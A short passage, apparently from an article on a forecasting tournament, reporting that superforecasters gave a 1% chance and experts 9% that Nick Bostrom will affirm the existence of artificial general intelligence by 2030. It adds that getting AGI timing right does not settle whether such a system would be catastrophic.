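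The next large set of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, that would be strong evidence that the experts understood the pace of AI better, but someone who correctly predicts when such a system will arrive can still be wrong about whether it will kill everyone.
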